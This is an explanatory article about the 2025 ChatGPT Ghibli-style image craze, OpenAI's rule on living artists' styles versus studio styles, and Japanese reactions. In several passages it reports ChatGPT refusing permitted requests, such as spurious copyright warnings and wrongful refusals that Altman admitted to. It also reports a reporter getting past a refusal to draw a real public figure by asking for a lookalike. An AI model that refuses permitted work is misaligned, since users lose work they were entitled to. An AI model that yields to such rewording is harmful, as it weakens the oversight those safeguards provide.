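# The Studio Ghibli-style images made with ChatGPT in March 2025 and the dispute over them in Japan

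## The new ChatGPT image tool and the spread of Ghibli-style pictures

In late March 2025, people around the world began using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to turn selfies, family photographs and internet memes into pictures that looked like stills from Studio Ghibli films. They used 4o image generation, a tool OpenAI had released on 25 March as part of its GPT-4o model. Within days, government accounts and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined in, while artists and lawyers argued over whether a company may let users generate pictures in a working studio's style by naming the studio.

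Studio Ghibli is an animation studio in western Tokyo. Its co-founder and best-known director, Hayao Miyazaki, made *My Neighbor Totoro*, *Kiki's Delivery Service* and *Spirited Away*. He was 84 when the tool came out. The year before, he had won his second Oscar, for *The Boy and the Heron*, likely his last feature according to The Star's *AI coming for anime but Ghibli's Miyazaki irreplaceable, son says* (2025). The studio is known for drawing by hand, and one animator spent 15 months on a four-second crowd scene in *The Wind Rises* (2013), according to Tokyo Weekender. In 2016, Miyazaki reacted angrily to a demonstration of AI animation, and the clip spread online again alongside the new pictures.

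### How the tool redraws a photograph

OpenAI's earlier image generator, DALL-E 3, was a separate program from the chatbot. When a ChatGPT user asked for a picture, the chat model wrote a prompt, and DALL-E drew from those words alone. A user who uploaded a beach photograph could therefore get a picture that included what the chat model had described (a couple, a dog, some sand) but didn't preserve the faces or the arrangement. Passing requests between the two programs also introduced mistakes. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, gives the example of users who asked for no elephants but got pictures with elephants in them.

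With GPT-4o, a single model took in both the request and the photograph and produced the new image. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the tool's risks and safeguards, lists "image-to-image transformation" first among the new capabilities. The model takes one or more images as input and produces a related or modified one. This was new for ChatGPT, but Willison's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) noted on launch day that Google's Gemini had offered it first.

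The two generators also work differently. DALL-E is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a picture. The GPT-4o generator is autoregressive. It builds an image roughly as a chatbot builds a sentence, predicting one piece (a "token") after another based on everything already in the conversation, including any uploaded photograph. Sulman Choudhry, ChatGPT's head of engineering, told Orosz (2025), in *Building, launching, and scaling ChatGPT Images*, that the system converts the request into a grid of image tokens, which a decoder then renders in several passes, so the picture starts out blurry and sharpens. The best guess at Interconnects was that a diffusion stage finishes the image, which would fit the blurry start.

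The model learns the style in training. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, in the University of Sydney's *ChatGPT's Studio Ghibli-style images show its creative power* (2025), explain that such a model encodes recurring patterns rather than storing film frames in any ordinary sense, although image generators do sometimes produce close imitations of pictures they were trained on. "Ghibli" is the name of one of these patterns, which includes a soft pastel palette. A user who uploads a photograph therefore needs only that word to have the people in it redrawn in the same arrangement and in the Ghibli style, without describing the palette or the line.

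*Inside the history of ChatGPT's viral Studio Ghibli-style images* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025), an Associated Press article, describes how Janu Lingeswaran, an entrepreneur who lives near Aachen in Germany, used the tool. On Wednesday 26 March he uploaded a photograph of his three-year-old ragdoll cat, Mali, and asked ChatGPT to convert it to the Ghibli style. According to OpenAI's description of its safeguards, the chat model could have refused at that point. Automated classifiers then checked the text and the photograph, the generator produced tokens, the decoder rendered them, and another monitor checked the output before the user saw it. The process could take up to a minute. The picture looked like both Mali and the cats in *My Neighbor Totoro* and *Kiki's Delivery Service*. Lingeswaran talked of printing it and hanging it on the wall.

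The model redraws the entire picture rather than just recolouring it, so it does not keep the composition exactly. When Willison uploaded a selfie and asked for a bear in it, the likeness survived but small details changed. OpenAI released a newer image model in December 2025, and in *新しい ChatGPT Images が登場* (2025) it advertised steadier lighting, composition and faces across repeated edits.

At launch, OpenAI did not allow edits of uploaded photographs of children. This rule also covered family pictures, because OpenAI's classifier treated any photograph showing both an adult and a child as a photograph of a child. In the company's own test, the classifier caught 97 per cent of the children. Yet O'Brien and Parvini mention a Ghibli-style version of "Disaster Girl", a well-known meme of a four-year-old smiling in front of a burning house, among the pictures circulating that week. Either the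 classifier missed the photograph or someone made the picture by describing the meme in words.

### The first ten days

Altman opened the launch video on Tuesday 25 March by saying, "Today we have one of the most fun, cool things we have ever launched," according to Fast Company Middle East. In the demonstration, OpenAI staff took a selfie and had ChatGPT turn it into an anime-style picture.

The same day, Grant Slatton, a software engineer in Seattle, posted a beach photograph of himself, his wife and their dog, redrawn in the Ghibli style. He wrote that there was "tremendous alpha right now" in sending your wife pictures like this ("alpha" is traders' slang for an edge over the market). By the following week the post had 46 million views, according to GeekWire, and other people had filled the replies with redrawn pictures of their own families. The couple had asked an artist friend to draw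 them in the Ghibli style for their wedding announcement in 2019, and Slatton told GeekWire that artists on the gig site Fiverr do such drawings for a few dollars. People were already imitating Ghibli by hand, and for money, before the tool cut the work to a minute and opened it to anyone with an account.

Accounts of how the craze started differ. Reidy (2025), in *For a Brief Moment, Everything Was Ghibli*, traces it to an innocuous post about winning credit at home with converted family photographs, which fits Slatton's post. Riemer and Peter say that it began with OpenAI itself and then spread among Silicon Valley engineers. Both accounts can be right, since OpenAI showed an anime selfie and a user supplied the studio's name. Waite (2025), in *Remember when Hayao Miyazaki called AI ‘an insult to life itself’?*, reported Altman's remark that week that OpenAI puts "a lot of thought into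 the initial examples" it shows with new technology. That suggests OpenAI chose the anime demonstration deliberately, but it is weak evidence that anyone planned a Ghibli craze. Choudhry told Orosz that the team had expected growth more like that of DALL-E 3 in 2023.

By Wednesday 26 March Altman had changed his profile picture on X to a Ghibli-style portrait. He also posted a joking account of his life, in which he works hard for a decade to build superintelligence "to cure cancer or whatever". For the first seven and a half years mostly nobody cares, for the next two and a half everybody hates him, and then one morning he gets hundreds of messages reading "look i made you into a twink ghibli style haha" ("twink" is gay slang for a slim, boyish young man). OpenAI had planned to give free users the tool on launch day, after paying users, but Altman now delayed this, writing that images were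 "wayyyy more popular than we expected".

On Thursday 27 March, Altman wrote in the week's best-known message that it was "super fun" to see people love the images, "but our GPUs are melting" (TechRadar, *‘Our GPUs are melting’*, 2025). GPUs are the processors that run the model. Altman said OpenAI would temporarily limit use while it made the tool more efficient, and that free users would soon get three images a day. He did not give the limit for paying users. *What we learned from a week of AI-generated cartoons* (GZERO Media) reports a wait of about five minutes after reaching the limit on a paid account. In a second post, reported by NDTV, Altman admitted that the tool was also refusing some images it should have allowed.

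According to Orosz, free users got access in stages from 27 March. Altman announced on Tuesday 1 April that all of them now had it (Northeast Herald, 2025). In between, he had asked people on X to "please chill" because the team needed sleep. Riemer and Peter write that the system crashed under the demand, but OpenAI's engineers told Orosz that ChatGPT slowed down and stayed up. They said this was partly because they spent a few days and nights rebuilding the image service so that free users' requests could wait in a queue until there was capacity. This is the company's own account, though it is consistent with the GZERO writer's experience of being told to wait. On 2 April Altman posted another Ghibli-style picture, this one of himself holding his sleeping baby son.

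### What OpenAI's figures count

Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, gave the first totals in a post on X in early April. Lightcap wrote that over 130 million users had made more than 700 million images since the launch, according to Business Standard's *'India is now our fastest-growing market', says OpenAI COO on ChatGPT boom*. That is an average of between five and six images per user. The user total covers both new and existing users who made at least one image, and the image total includes pictures of every kind, such as logos and posters.

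Orosz's May 2025 article, based on interviews with Choudhry and another OpenAI engineering head, Srinivas Narayanan, gives a different figure of 100 million new users in the first week. This figure counts everyone who signed up, whether or not they made an image. The article's subtitle combines it with the image count, as 100 million new users generating 700 million images. That cannot be right if Lightcap's figures are correct, because at least 30 million of the people making images were already customers.

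On Monday 31 March, Altman posted that "we added one million users in the last hour," compared with a million in ChatGPT's first five days, 26 months earlier (post reproduced in TechSpot, 2025). The figure describes one peak hour on the sixth day after the image tool's launch. Morris (2025), in *Sam Altman says 1 million people signed up for ChatGPT*, dates the launch of a new version of the chatbot to that Monday, which makes the spike look like a launch-day response.

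None of these published figures gives a separate count for the Ghibli-style images, but Orosz calls them one of the most common uses of the tool.

### Governments join in

On 27 March, two days after the launch, the official White House account on X posted a Ghibli-style picture of a weeping woman in handcuffs. The Daily Beast's *Trump Admin Posts Its Most Unhinged Meme Yet* (2025) describes a stout immigration officer putting the restraints on her in front of an American flag. The picture depicted Virginia Basora-Gonzalez, a citizen of the Dominican Republic. The United States had deported her after a conviction for fentanyl trafficking, and immigration officers arrested her in Philadelphia on 13 March after she came back. Know Your Meme's *Studio Ghibli AI Generator* reports that the post received more than 51 million views in a day.

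Critics thought the meme was cruel. Charlie Warzel of *The Atlantic*, quoted by GZERO Media, objected to adding an arrest photograph "to a light-hearted viral trend". The White House's deputy communications director replied that it was disappointing that people were more upset about the meme than about fentanyl, and added, "the arrests will continue. The memes will continue." NOTUS reported that an official later used the same line when the White House posted a photograph altered to make an arrested Minnesota activist appear to be crying.

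If the picture of Basora-Gonzalez came from ChatGPT, OpenAI's safeguards probably would not have stopped it. The company's launch announcement, *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), stressed restrictions on nudity and graphic violence in pictures of real people, and a cartoon of an arrest need not contain either. OpenAI had also loosened its rules for adult public figures. It had tried to block all pictures of them in DALL-E, but it now let users make them, citing benefits that included satire and political speech, and allowed public figures who objected to opt out.

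In practice, the tool applied its rules on depicting real people inconsistently. When the GZERO writer asked for a cartoon of Donald Trump, ChatGPT returned a message that it could not create images of real people, including public figures, although OpenAI's stated policy contained no such ban. This may have been one of the mistaken refusals Altman had mentioned. The writer then asked for a person "resembling Donald Trump but not exactly like him" and received an image of Trump with a slightly wider face. After a few more requests, ChatGPT produced a realistic picture of the president falling down some steps.

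On Friday 28 March, the Indian government's MyGovIndia account posted a flattering set of Ghibli-style scenes from the career of the prime minister, Narendra Modi, with the caption "Main character? No. He's the whole storyline." The set had 15 images, according to Rediff's *From Modi to Tendulkar* (2025). They show Modi with Trump, with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and in army uniform (LatestLY, 2025). The cricketer Sachin Tendulkar posted his own and asked what would happen if Ghibli made cricket. Lightcap said in early April that India was ChatGPT's fastest-growing market, and Altman posted an anime picture of himself in an Indian cricket team shirt, according to SiliconIndia's *India Leads as Fastest Growing ChatGPT Market, Says OpenAI COO*.

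These official posts changed the argument about the trend. A family portrait in Miyazaki's style can pass for a fan's tribute, but the White House used the style of a studio famous for gentle, hand-drawn films to mock a prisoner, without the studio's involvement.

### OpenAI in Japan

OpenAI opened an office in Tokyo, its first in Asia, on 15 April 2024 (Inquirer, *OpenAI comes to Asia with new office in Tokyo*, 2024). Tadao Nagasaki became president of OpenAI Japan, responsible for leading "commercial and market engagement efforts" there and building the local team (OpenAI, 2024).

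OpenAI's Tokyo office has made no known statement about the Ghibli-style pictures. The company in the United States told reporters that ChatGPT blocks requests for the style of an individual living artist but permits "broader studio styles".

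## OpenAI's rule on living artists and studio styles

OpenAI published its ban on living artists' styles when it released the tool on 25 March. Two days later, after Ghibli-style images had spread widely on social media, the press reported that the company allowed studio styles.

### The rule at launch and its 2023 version

The ban takes up one short paragraph of the launch-day system card, under the heading "Artist Styles". OpenAI wrote that the model can imitate the look of some artists' work when a user puts the artist's name in the prompt, and that this had "raised important questions and concerns within the creative community". The company therefore chose "a conservative approach with this version" while it learned how that community would use the tool. It added a refusal for attempts to generate an image "in the style of a living artist". The paragraph doesn't define a style, mention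 studios or explain why the rule covers only living artists.

Most of this wording was nearly eighteen months old. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes the same ability, concerns and refusal in almost identical sentences. OpenAI also promised in 2023 to keep a blocklist of living artists' names, which the 2025 card doesn't mention. The 2023 card also has a section on copyright and trademarks, but the 2025 card does not. In that section, OpenAI warned that prompts drawing on popular culture could produce characters or designs that belong to someone else, and said that it rewrote or refused some of those prompts.

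The 2023 tool's instructions were stricter than its card suggested. Willison (2023) reproduced ChatGPT's instructions for writing DALL-E 3 prompts. ChatGPT was not allowed to use the style of any artist whose last work was less than 100 years old, such as Picasso or Frida Kahlo, but it could use Van Gogh's or Klimt's. When a user named a forbidden artist, ChatGPT had to replace the name with three adjectives for the style, add an artistic movement or era, and mention the artist's main medium. According to The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI*, the chatbot gave the same text to different accounts, which suggests that it hadn't made the instructions up.

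A user who asked for a cat in Picasso's style would therefore get one with Picasso's traits, generated from a prompt that didn't name him. The 2023 card illustrates the difference with two prompts, one for a "Picasso-inspired" cat and one that keeps only the abstract features and the bright, bold colours. Even in its strict form, the rule was better at removing artists' names from prompts than at preventing imitation of their styles.

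OpenAI seems to have dropped the 100-year limit by March 2025. Axios' *ChatGPT's new image generator blurs copyright lines* (2025) describes the reporter's launch-week experiments with the styles of Keith Haring, who died in 1990, and LeRoy Neiman, who died in 2012. A rule about living artists allows both styles, but the 2023 instructions would have excluded them. OpenAI called its new approach conservative, though it was looser than the previous one.

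On 27 March the technology site eWeek published an article by Jackson (2025), *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*, which wrongly presented the refusal to copy living artists' styles as a new rule. It told readers that the fun "didn't last long" because the system card "now states" that the tool refuses such requests. OpenAI dates the card 25 March, the day of the release, so the refusal was public before most people had seen a Ghibli-style picture. Jackson also acknowledged that the 2023 card had said the same. The trend continued after the article, and the Indian government posted its set of pictures of Modi on 28 March.

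### What OpenAI said in reply

When the Associated Press asked about the trend on 27 March, OpenAI replied that it permits "broader studio styles", which people had used for "truly delightful and inspired original fan creations", O'Brien and Parvini reported. Axios printed a longer version the next day, in which OpenAI said its goal was "as much creative freedom as possible" and that it would keep refining its policies based on use and feedback. The statement refers to "individual living artists" where the card has "a living artist", and the added word allows for studio styles.

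PC Gamer's *OpenAI's GPT-4o model gets image generation update* quotes Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, as telling the *Wall Street Journal* the same week that OpenAI has policies that "prevent us from generating images that directly mimic any living artists' work". Lightcap also said that the company respected artists' rights "in terms of how we do the output". That assurance covers only the pictures the tool produces, not those it was trained on. OpenAI told the newspaper that its training material was "publicly available data" and material from partners such as the stock-image company Shutterstock. A picture can be publicly available without its owner having agreed to its use in training. According to The Phoblographer, artists who don't want OpenAI to train on their work have to submit a form to the company.

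OpenAI did not reply when O'Brien and Parvini asked whether it had a licence from Studio Ghibli. It also left unanswered a question raised by Josh Weigensberg, a lawyer they interviewed, about whether it had trained the model on Miyazaki's or Ghibli's work at all. The images ChatGPT produced make it very likely that the training data contained pictures labelled with the studio's name, but those could have been posters, stills or fan drawings rather than the films. Later disclosures haven't settled the matter. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) lists information from the public internet, from partners, and from users and the company's own trainers, but doesn't name any film or studio.

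Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, gave a fuller defence of the launch policy in an essay that week, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). Jang wrote that the company was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to narrower rules aimed at preventing real-world harm, and that staff at AI companies "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. Jang argued that broad bans feel safe but require small everyday pleasures, such as making better memes, to be justified against hypothetical worst cases. As an example, Jang said the model used to refuse requests to make a person in a picture heavier, which implied that being heavy was offensive.

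The essay doesn't discuss artists' styles, and the living-artist refusal fits its reasoning badly. The refusal applies equally to an art student copying a painter to learn from her and to someone faking her work for sale. If the test is real-world harm, OpenAI would need to show that imitating a living illustrator does harm and that imitating a working studio doesn't. Jang defends the opt-out for public figures, but the essay doesn't raise the obvious alternative of a similar list for artists and studios who object to imitation.

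Altman defended the pictures more broadly in April on a podcast hosted by Varun Mayya. He said that making it easier for everyone to create content had been "a big net win for society" (Geo News' *Altman defends AI art after Ghibli outcry, terms it 'net win'* (2025)), but admitted that there were "negative things about it for sure".

At the TED conference on 11 April, three days after that report, TED's head, Chris Anderson, showed Altman a picture he had made of Charlie Brown, from the comic strip *Peanuts*, and said it looked like theft of intellectual property. The audience applauded. "You can clap about that all you want. Enjoy," Altman replied, according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI's Sam Altman on the Future of AI Safety* (2025). He then said the tool won't work in the style of a living artist, but it will if the user asks for a particular "vibe", "this studio" or an art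 movement. Asked where the line should be, he said copyright law and fair use had sorted out such questions before.

Altman also suggested there could be "a revenue model" for paying artists who opted in when users asked for their style by name. Anderson thought it should be possible in principle to work out each artist's share. Altman was less sure, and compared the problem to asking a songwriter how much of a new song came from each song they heard in childhood. Anderson answered that he meant only cases where the user names someone. A name in a prompt is indeed much easier to count than an influence. This also applies to the name "Ghibli", but Altman's proposal was about individual artists.

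### Whether a studio's style is different

None of these replies explains why a studio's style should get less protection than an artist's. The most plausible case for the distinction goes roughly like this:

- A living artist's style is bound up with one person's name and income, so a tool that supplies it on demand can take that person's work.
- A studio's style is the joint product of many people and belongs to no one of them.
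- Using a shared style is therefore like working in a genre, which artists have always done.
- Fans get real enjoyment from it, and a company should refuse them only where it can point to a harm.

OpenAI came closest to stating the first of these in its system card, which cited the creative community's worries. At TED, Altman listed a studio alongside a "vibe" and an art movement, which implies the comparison with genres. The last is Jang's argument applied to Ghibli.

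The argument is weakest where it treats a jointly created style as a genre. Because many people drew Ghibli's films, more living artists have a stake in the look. Under OpenAI's rule, a freelance illustrator can expect the tool to refuse requests for her style, but an animator who spent a career at Ghibli can't. Unlike an art movement, Ghibli is also a company that still makes money from pictures that look like this, and large numbers of free ones could hurt it in much the same way as they would hurt an illustrator. The rule as OpenAI has stated it also doesn't specify how many people make a studio, so it is unclear whether it would protect an illustrator who trades under a studio's name.

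The rule is hardest to apply to Miyazaki. PC Gamer quoted Lightcap's promise about living artists, then remarked that Miyazaki is "still very much alive". O'Brien and Parvini described users' images as being in Miyazaki's distinct style, and compared Lingeswaran's cat picture to two of his films. Under the rule as OpenAI states it, ChatGPT should refuse a request for "Miyazaki style" and accept one for "Ghibli style", although most users would expect the same picture from both.

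Ghibli's films don't all look alike, which makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that the look belongs to the studio and that Miyazaki is only its most famous contributor. *The Tale of the Princess Kaguya* (2013), by the studio's other great director, Isao Takahata, has loose, sketchy lines and pale washes of watercolour, with large parts of the frame left white. In the ChatGPT trend, "Ghibli" instead meant the rounded faces, soft colours and lush backgrounds of Miyazaki's films. The studio style that OpenAI allowed users to copy was therefore the one most closely tied to a living artist.

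The rule still has some practical advantages. A company can check prompts against a list of artists' names, but it would struggle to decide how much of a studio's look comes from one person. Living individuals created many popular styles (Matt Groening created *The Simpsons*, for example), and banning all of them would rule out much of what fans have long drawn by hand. The distinction is therefore workable, but that doesn't show that imitating Ghibli is harmless.

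The artist Karla Ortiz, who is suing other makers of image generators for copyright infringement, objected on grounds that don't depend on who owns the style. "That's using Ghibli's branding, their name, their work, their reputation," she told O'Brien and Parvini, to promote OpenAI's products. She called it exploitation and said it showed how little such companies care about artists' livelihoods. There is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI used the style for promotion. A user may have been the first to bring in the studio's name, but Altman then adopted a Ghibli-style profile picture and announced record sign-ups during the craze. The Axios reporter, who enjoyed the tool, had a similar complaint. The reporter had long imagined studios using AI to let fans into their worlds, and now OpenAI was doing it alone, "with no money going to creators". OpenAI does pay some rights holders, including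 Axios, whose story archive it pays to access.

OpenAI's remarks about creative freedom and delightful fan creations concern users and don't address Ortiz's point that the company itself gained from the studio's name. Altman's idea of sharing revenue comes closer to addressing it, but he offered it as something to explore and limited it to artists who opt in.

### The same request, refused and granted

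ChatGPT didn't apply the studio exception reliably. A few days into the trend, The Decoder, a German site that covers AI, reported that the chatbot had apparently stopped making Ghibli-style images and was showing a copyright warning. The site then corrected itself. *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles* now explains that in The Decoder's own tests, some requests for the style produced the warning and others produced the picture. The Decoder concluded that the warnings might be a quirk of the language model rather than a deliberate restriction.

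Figures in the system card make this plausible. OpenAI measured how often its safeguards let through requests that its policies allow. On prompts from outside testers who were trying to get around the safeguards, the automatic filters alone let through 94.1 per cent of acceptable requests. When the chat model could also refuse, the figure fell to 85.6 per cent. On prompts that resembled everyday use, it fell only from 99.6 to 99.3 per cent. The chat model sometimes refused requests it should have accepted, mostly when they looked risky. OpenAI gave no separate figures for style requests, so the data don't show how often this happened with Ghibli.

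Axios had the same experience with the style of *The Simpsons*. ChatGPT turned many photographs into *Simpsons* characters, but once it refused because the series was "a copyrighted and trademarked property". It also declined to draw *Simpsons*-style cartoonists holding signs such as "AI stole my job", saying the picture might seem to mock people who had lost work. Most of the refusals the reporter received came after much of the image had already appeared, which suggests that the checks on finished pictures were responsible as well as the chat model.

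PC Gamer reports that in launch week ChatGPT refused to make a Ghibli version of the cover of the Beatles' *Abbey Road*, citing the album cover as the problem. This refusal looks more deliberate than the warnings The Decoder received, because the request involved a particular copyrighted photograph as well as a style. Those warnings contradicted OpenAI's stated policy, but users couldn't tell that from the message on the screen.

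### The rule in 2026

OpenAI has since replaced the image model more than once, and its recent documents no longer mention artists' styles. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published on 21 April, focuses on realistic fakes of people and events and on images that could help someone make biological weapons. The card for Images 2.5, dated 8 September, reports how the safeguards performed in nine policy areas, including sexual content, hate, political images, and a catch-all category that includes religious figures and fabricated depictions of real people. None of the nine is about artists' styles or copyright.

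OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "attempts to infringe on intellectual property rights of others". Whether imitating a living artist or a studio counts as such an attempt depends on the law, and the policies don't address the question.

An illustrator can't learn from either of the 2026 cards or the usage policies whether ChatGPT will still turn down a request for her style. The refusal may well have survived from 2025, because OpenAI writes that each new model's safeguards build on those of the one before. But the launch-day card described the refusal as a cautious choice for "this version" of the tool, and OpenAI has released several models since.

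## What Miyazaki condemned in 2016, and what Japanese artists and Studio Ghibli said later

Critics of the Ghibli-style images often quoted Miyazaki, who in 2016 called an AI experiment "an insult to life itself". He was talking about an animated figure that used its head as a foot, and he has made no known public comment on the ChatGPT images. His son Goro and his longtime producer, Toshio Suzuki, did not give their views of the trend until August and September 2026.

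### The scene in the documentary

The remark comes from a 50-minute documentary that NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, showed on 13 November 2016. Miyazaki was 75 and had retired from feature films three years earlier. According to Loveridge's *Hayao Miyazaki Calls AI CG Animation Presentation 'An Insult to Life Itself'*, the programme was about *Kemushi no Boro*, a 12-minute computer-animated film about a tiny caterpillar, which Miyazaki was making for the Ghibli Museum in Tokyo.

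In one scene, Nobuo Kawakami shows Miyazaki and Suzuki an experiment. Kawakami ran Dwango, an internet company with its own AI laboratory, and was training as a producer at Ghibli. His team had used a self-learning program to make a human-shaped computer model move forward, and then move faster. Tokyo Reporter's *Hayao Miyazaki blasts animators on NHK over AI-generated ‘zombie’ clip* gives the fullest account of what followed, with the dialogue in translation. Kawakami explains that the program has no sense of pain and no idea that the head is important, so it uses the head like a foot. He suggests that the movement might suit a zombie game, and that AI could produce "disturbing movements that humans can't think of".

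Miyazaki replies by describing a friend with a physical disability, who "has a hard time even just doing a high-five". He says he can't watch the animation and find it interesting. He says the people who make such things probably don't consider pain, and he calls the result "extremely unpleasant". They can make something disturbing if they want to, he adds, but he doesn't want to connect it to his studio's work. He then says the famous line, which Tokyo Reporter translates as "It really feels like it's some sort of insult toward life." After a silence, Kawakami says that this was only an experiment and that the team had no plans to show it to the world. Miyazaki answers that he had fully intended to be understanding about that.

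Suzuki also asks the team where they hope to end up, and one of them says they want "a machine that can draw pictures the same way a person does". The programme then cuts to Miyazaki at his drawing board. He says he feels that the last day of the Earth is close because "people are the ones losing their confidence". Because of the cut, viewers can't tell how long after the meeting he said this or what he was responding to.

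The scene divided Japanese viewers at the time. Some accused Miyazaki of prejudice for comparing his friend to a zombie-like figure. The cartoonist Junichi Inoue defended him as an animator "whose origin lies in empathy", for whom "even a single line is life".

### Whether he was condemning AI art

When the clip spread again in March 2025, many English speakers saw a stronger translation, which 404 Media's *Hayao Miyazaki, Who Said AI Is ‘Insult to Life Itself’* quotes at length. In it, "extremely unpleasant" becomes "I am utterly disgusted", and Miyazaki's refusal to connect the animation to his work becomes "I would never wish to incorporate this technology into my work at all". Tokyo Reporter's version of that last sentence doesn't contain the word "technology". If Miyazaki said only that he didn't want "this" near his work, he may have meant the writhing figure and the attitude behind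 it.

Many people nevertheless took the remark as a condemnation of AI, or of AI art in general. 404 Media wrote that Miyazaki "famously called artificial intelligence" an insult to life, although its next paragraph described the demonstration accurately. *Why Japan's animation industry has embraced AI* (Lee, 2025) reported that "AI-generated content" had disgusted Miyazaki. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Studio Ghibli co-founder Hayao Miyazaki on AI* described the remark as "decrying the rise of machine-made art".

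Some retellings also changed details of the scene. The Daily Star's *What Hayao Miyazaki thinks about Ai-generated art* describes Kawakami's team as "a group of students". Asia Business Daily's *Copyright Infringement Controversy Heats Up in Japan's Industry* reports that Miyazaki spoke of an insult to drawings "which embody a person's lifelong effort". No such remark appears in the translations from Tokyo Reporter or 404 Media, and adding it turns his complaint about indifference to pain into a defence of drawing by hand.

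The Star noted that Miyazaki was reacting to a zombie-like computer graphic. The Decoder argued that the video doesn't show a general rejection of AI, and that Miyazaki "certainly did not have in mind" today's image generators. It added that he could oppose using AI to create new art and still accept fans using it for fan fiction.

This narrower interpretation fits the scene well as far as the "insult to life" remark. Miyazaki's reasons up to that point all concern pain and his friend, and he doesn't mention copying or artists' jobs. On those grounds he would have little objection to a redrawn family photograph, though he might well object to the White House's cartoon of a weeping prisoner. He wasn't rejecting computers in animation either, since he was making a computer-animated film at the time. According to Loveridge, he had said earlier that he didn't consider hand-drawn animation better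 than computer animation.

The end of the scene is harder to explain as a reaction to one ugly demonstration. Kawakami's team said their goal was a machine that draws pictures the way a person does, which is a fair description of what OpenAI released in 2025. If Miyazaki was thinking of that goal when he spoke of people losing confidence, he was criticising the wish for such a machine, however pleasant its pictures. The Decoder accepts that his remark suggests a broader scepticism about AI. But the link between the team's stated goal and Miyazaki's remark depends on how the documentary's makers edited them together.

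The footage is therefore reasonable evidence that Miyazaki disliked the idea of a machine that draws, but very weak evidence of what he would think of fans using one. His remark about confidence would have supported critics of ChatGPT better than the one about an insult to life.

### Japanese artists and the trend

The best-known Japanese complaint came from Megumi Ishitani, who directed *One Piece Fan Letter*, a special from the pirate series *One Piece*. Shinzo, in *Use of AI in Ghibli art outrages One Piece director*, dates her posts on X to 2 April 2025. Ishitani wrote that she was in despair that Japanese people were using "Ghibli AI" and devaluing the Ghibli brand. In another post, according to the English translation, she wrote, "I want legal action to be taken," because she couldn't stand seeing Ghibli treated with such disregard. She was sure the studio hadn't given permission and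 asked why this was being allowed. She also wrote, "You've tarnished Ghibli. I'll never forgive you." Some users responded by sending her Ghibli-style pictures of herself, which she called "really horrible".

Ishitani was defending another company's name and didn't claim that the tool had copied her own work. Her complaint closely resembles Karla Ortiz's objection that OpenAI was using Ghibli's reputation. It also depends on the lack of permission. *One Piece* itself has a reading app with an AI portrait generator, but the series' creator, Eiichiro Oda, had agreed to that.

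English-language coverage sometimes groups Ishitani with Henry Thurlow, another animator who has worked on *One Piece*, who said that making the images was "akin to trolling". Otaku USA's *Animators From One Piece and More Respond to OpenAI’s Studio Ghibli AI* identifies Thurlow as American, so his comments are little evidence of opinion in Japan. Few other prominent Japanese animators seem to have spoken publicly about the trend. The Decoder remarked early on that other affected studios and artists had stayed silent.

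Despite their silence, many Japanese artists were already worried about AI. Arts Workers Japan surveyed nearly 27,000 people in creative fields in 2023, and Lee reports that 94 per cent of artists were concerned about AI infringing their copyright. About 60 per cent feared losing their jobs to it. The survey took place two years before the Ghibli craze, so it can't show what artists thought of the pictures.

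The Nippon Anime and Film Culture Association (NAFCA), which campaigns for better conditions in the industry, warned that it would be "very difficult in the future to bring fair revenue to creators" on projects made with generative AI, *Anime Leaders Warn Against AI's Dystopian Impact* reports. Many animators already earn very little. A 2024 NAFCA report found that hourly pay below Japan's minimum wage was common, according to Lee.

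The Japan Cartoonists Association later issued a joint statement with 17 publishers. According to Anime News Network, they supported the development of AI but would not tolerate copyright infringement and would take legal action where necessary. They were responding to Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, not to the images of March 2025.

Some Japanese studios were already using similar tools. Hiroshi Kawakami, vice-president of the animation studio K&K Design, told Lee that his company uses a customised version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, for colouring, backgrounds and turning photographs and videos into anime. With two drawings as input, the studio can produce a five-second clip in a day instead of a week. Kawakami called AI's role "supporting" and said it couldn't replace people's visual judgement or ideas. He was talking about production and gave no opinion on the Ghibli-style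 images.

Roland Kelts, a Japanese-American writer who teaches at Waseda University in Tokyo, gave Lee two explanations for this openness. The more convincing one is that the industry has too few young animators and pays them badly for hard work, which gives studios a practical reason to automate. He also said that Japanese people are less afraid of AI and robots because in Shinto all things have a spirit, but the survey makes that hard to accept as a description of artists.

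### A forged warning letter

On 26 March 2025, a user on X announced an app that turned any photograph into a Ghibli-style picture. The next day, the same user posted what appeared to be a warning letter from the studio's lawyers and promised to fight it. For a day or so, Ghibli seemed to have already done what Ishitani would soon demand. Anime Corner's *Studio Ghibli Denies Issuing a Warning After Fake Letter Circulates Online* says several media outlets published stories based on the letter.

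The letter was fake. It accused the app, called Gib, of infringing Ghibli's copyright by borrowing its visual style, and of misleading people into thinking the studio had endorsed the app. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, found no trace online of the law firm named in the letter, Sakura & Hoshino LLP. An email to the firm bounced, and its telephone number had the 555 prefix that American films and television use for fictional numbers. On 28 March, the studio told NHK, "We have not issued any warning letter." The user hinted the same day that the app was fake too. By the time Alt News published its findings, the original post had more than five million views.

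The fake letter was a complaint against a small app, not OpenAI, but Asia Business Daily described it as a warning about images made with ChatGPT. Alt News reported correctly on the letter but repeated the claim that Miyazaki had called AI-generated art an insult to life.

### What Ghibli's leaders said

Apart from denying the letter, the studio said nothing about the trend that spring. Asia Business Daily reported in April that Ghibli's parent company, the broadcaster Nippon Television, hadn't issued a statement either. Nippon Television had bought a 42.3 per cent stake in Ghibli in 2023 and managed the studio's operations outside animation production, so the newspaper expected any statement to come from the broadcaster. Goro Miyazaki and Suzuki did comment in interviews.

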